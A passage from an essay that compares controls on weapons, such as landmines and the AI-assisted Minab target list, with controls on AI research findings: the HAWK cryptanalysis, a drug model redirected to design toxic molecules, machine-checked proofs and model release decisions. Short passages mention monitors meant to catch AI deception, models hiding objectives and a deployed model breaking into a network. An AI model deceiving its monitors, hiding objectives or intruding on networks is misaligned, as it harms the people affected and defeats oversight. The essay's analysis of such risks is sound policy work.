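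States tried to supply the features that mines lack by agreeing on restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, which required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could work. Most states then decided that these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those mines in 1997. No such ban covers mines meant for vehicles. According to the ICRC, some military powers won't give up anti-personnel mines before their likely enemies do.

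Weapons, like AI research, can cause harm that is late, scattered and hard to trace, and a commander cannot judge such harm at the moment of use. Expiry dates on findings correspond to time limits on mines, but a ban on findings that spread beyond anyone's control would mostly stop useful research.

### Target lists and the school in Minab

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that helps people choose targets. The list this software produces is a set of findings, because each entry is a claim that a building or vehicle is a military objective. Relying on that claim means attacking the building or vehicle.

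According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the United States used a program of this kind, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of suggested targets on the first day at roughly 1,000. That day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Most of the victims were children, as AP (2026) reports, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

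The targeting data was years out of date. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but military systems didn't share information and the note went unread. Officers should check old entries against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to make this check, which officials ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

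Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Semafor's sources blamed people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that this strike did not necessarily involve the AI-powered part of Maven. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site and that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several causes. Erfan (2026) covered the review under a headline that blames only AI, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared on 23 October.

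This wartime case has the same tracing problem as research. Within eleven days, military investigators had a preliminary answer about whose missile it was. Nearly eight months later, outsiders still could not say how the school had got onto the list or what part a machine had played.

The missing check, comparing old and new images, was easy. If it takes half an hour per target, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 63 people for one working day. An air force can assign that many people or strike fewer targets. The standard, to take all feasible precautions, already existed, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a plain failure to meet it. With more people or fewer targets, a person could have checked each entry, and in that respect Minab was a speed failure. Slower work wouldn't have solved the problem of the unread note, because the systems would still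 have been unconnected.

The ignored warnings are a good reason for a research laboratory to block the use of expired findings instead of only displaying a warning.

### The attack on HAWK

Research can also take effect as quickly as a strike. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message comes from its supposed sender. It was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, for schemes that quantum computers could not break. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* also records the withdrawal.

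The one-day figure is a little misleading because Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, giving them about four weeks or more to study it. The designers were still far quicker than journals, which took 33 months on average to retract a paper.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version of HAWK in a few hours on one server. Checking the attack was quick, mainly because anyone can test it by running it. Anthropic's other result was an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Nobody can run that attack, because it needs an impossible amount of data. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

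Running an attack also exposes false claims quickly. On 25 June, four researchers published a different attack on HAWK that they believed would be fast if four unproven assumptions held. Ten days later, Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time*, showed with AI help that one assumption was faulty. In the experiments, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded at a very small size, and none of 51 succeeded at twice that size. The lack of successes at the larger size proves little, because 51 attempts at the earlier success rate would all fail about 70% of the time. Better evidence is that a quantity governing how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when the size doubled.

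The successful attack is also easy to trace. *HAWK* (Van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain hidden symmetry could at least halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. The AI found such a symmetry, and the designers withdrew the scheme. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports Van Gent's view that only one modest step had been missing, and adds that a human reached similar results later that week.

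HAWK was weakened but not completely broken. For one version, HAWK-512, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about ten million years. The designers could have restored the lost security with larger keys, but HAWK would then have been too inefficient to compete.

These effects were harmless because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. If banks had been using it for ten years, an attack that worked in practice would have let criminals forge signatures while engineers spent months or years replacing the scheme. The same finding's effects would have been much harder to contain or stop. Some of the six features therefore depend on the circumstances in which a finding is made, and a standards agency improves those circumstances by inviting attacks before anyone relies on a scheme.

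### Knowledge that is dangerous because it is correct

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that they had redirected a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of them.

Repeating an experiment, auditing a sample of claims and withdrawing a paper protect people from mistakes, but they offer no protection here. Confirming a candidate would make the list more dangerous, and withdrawing the paper would not make a poison safe. A time limit on the run would also do little, because at a steady rate 30 minutes would still yield more than 3,000 candidates. Slowing the work to human pace would not remove the problem either, since a single usable molecule found after a year could be enough to cause harm.

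Of the conditions, the one on types of target helps here, applied to the questions that a model may work on. Before the run, a laboratory also has to decide who may run such a model and who may see what it produces. Similarly, states banned certain exploding bullets and blinding lasers before anyone had used those weapons in battle, and the ICRC cites these bans as examples of the most successful.

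This case doesn't show how much the list would have helped someone who wanted to do harm. A proposed molecule is only a prediction, and making and using a poison takes other skills. But a laboratory can't wait for better evidence, because that evidence would itself be dangerous.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking works best for formal proofs. Lean is a programming language with a carefully written core that tests each step of a mathematical argument. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

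Lean rejects an invalid step in a proof whether its author is careful, careless or hostile. The number of proofs also matters less, because a computer can check thousands in the time a referee takes to read one.

Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what people meant. OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, whereas most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. A reader who knew only that a computer had checked "the Navier–Stokes proof" could easily think the version without an outside force had been proved.

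Worse mismatches are possible. Suppose an agent proves that every monitor with properties A and B catches all deceptions. If no monitor can have both properties, the theorem is true and Lean accepts it, but it applies to no real monitor. A reviewer has to notice this by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes work, but much less than reading the 166 pages of OpenAI's report. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs, partly because some papers now include 50 pages of proofs that referees don't have to read.

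Lean also makes it easy to trace which proofs depend on a given result. A formal proof refers explicitly to the results it uses, so if someone corrects a faulty definition, the computer can recheck the whole library and list the proofs that no longer work. This gives a laboratory a register of dependent works that it would otherwise have to build itself, but the register omits people who relied on a theorem outside the library, such as an engineer who read about it in a newspaper.

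Few questions in a safety assessment can be stated precisely enough to prove. A proof might establish that a program never writes to a certain file, but nobody has a formal statement of "this model is not hiding an objective" that experts would accept as meaning the same thing.

### The cases side by side

The table also includes the Kabul strike and the beta-blocker trials for comparison. The last row assumes the developer runs the model on its own computers.

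| Case | Bounded | Immediate | Visible | Traceable | Stoppable | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Landmines | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Target list (Minab) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| HAWK attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic molecules | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
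| Machine-checked proof | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Beta-blocker trials | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Decision to deploy a model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

The scores involve judgement. The Minab entry gets "partly" for immediacy because it sat in a database for years but caused harm within moments of someone relying on it. It gets "yes" for stoppability because anyone with access could have deleted it before the launch.

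Changing a few scores would not cleanly separate war from research. The only row with "yes" throughout is a research finding, while landmines have one "yes". These cases were chosen to be unusual, so they don't show how common each pattern is. A rule-maker who knows nothing else about a finding should probably still expect it to resemble the beta-blocker trials more than the HAWK attack.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because each feature affects the need for control differently. The proof clearly passes on only two features, but it needs less supervision than most of the other cases because a computer can check whether it meets the standard. The toxic molecules need the strictest control before the run because little can be done afterwards.

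### Deciding to deploy a model

Several conditions for human control of weapons fit a developer's decision to deploy an AI model well. Identifiable people make the decision on a particular day, based on a safety assessment. They can refuse, and an investigator can later ask what they knew. A responsible chain of command can make the decision, named people can answer for it, and the developer can start with a few users and keep the ability to switch the model off.

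The fit is only partial, as the table's last row suggests. If a deployed model breaks into a company's network, investigators may be able to find out which model did it and who approved its release. If the model gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice, the harm will be as hard to trace as the harm from beta-blockers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can no longer limit or stop the effects of that decision. There is also no agreed standard for how the committee should combine its evidence, parts of which may rest on the same false assumption.

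The legal review of a new weapon is a closer military counterpart to AI research than the strike is. Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says that the reviewer of an autonomous weapon must be able to understand, predict and explain how it works. A state must review the weapon again if its function changes, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. An AI developer could likewise reassess a model after retraining it or giving it powerful new tools. However, the ICRC warns that reviews are not enough by themselves and that autonomous weapons are hard to review well.

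The main objection to relying on this decision is that it comes too late. By then, an unsound monitoring method may already have filtered the model's training data. The committee sees a summary of work it had no part in, and the company has spent a lot of money on a model it wants to sell. The Minab case supports this objection. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision there. If he is right, the human's approval didn't save the school, because the mistake was already in the data.

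The objection is right that a final decision can't replace checks on the findings, but the two can work together. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 assessments, a dangerous model is mistaken for a safe one, and the committee catches a quarter of these mistakes. It then approves 15 dangerous models. If better checks during the research cut the mistakes to 10, and records of those checks help the committee catch half of them, it approves 5.

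A late decision can change what people do earlier. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Journals review a trial only after it ends, but the rule changed how researchers started their trials. A release committee could likewise announce a year ahead that it will ignore any finding that lacks complete records or has not been independently repeated. This works only if the committee treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse release and the company accepts the refusal.

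Part of the objection still holds even then, because keeping records and repeating the work don't help when nobody knows how to judge the findings. A developer may also use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, so the committee should decide before the first use that could do serious harm, including use inside the company.
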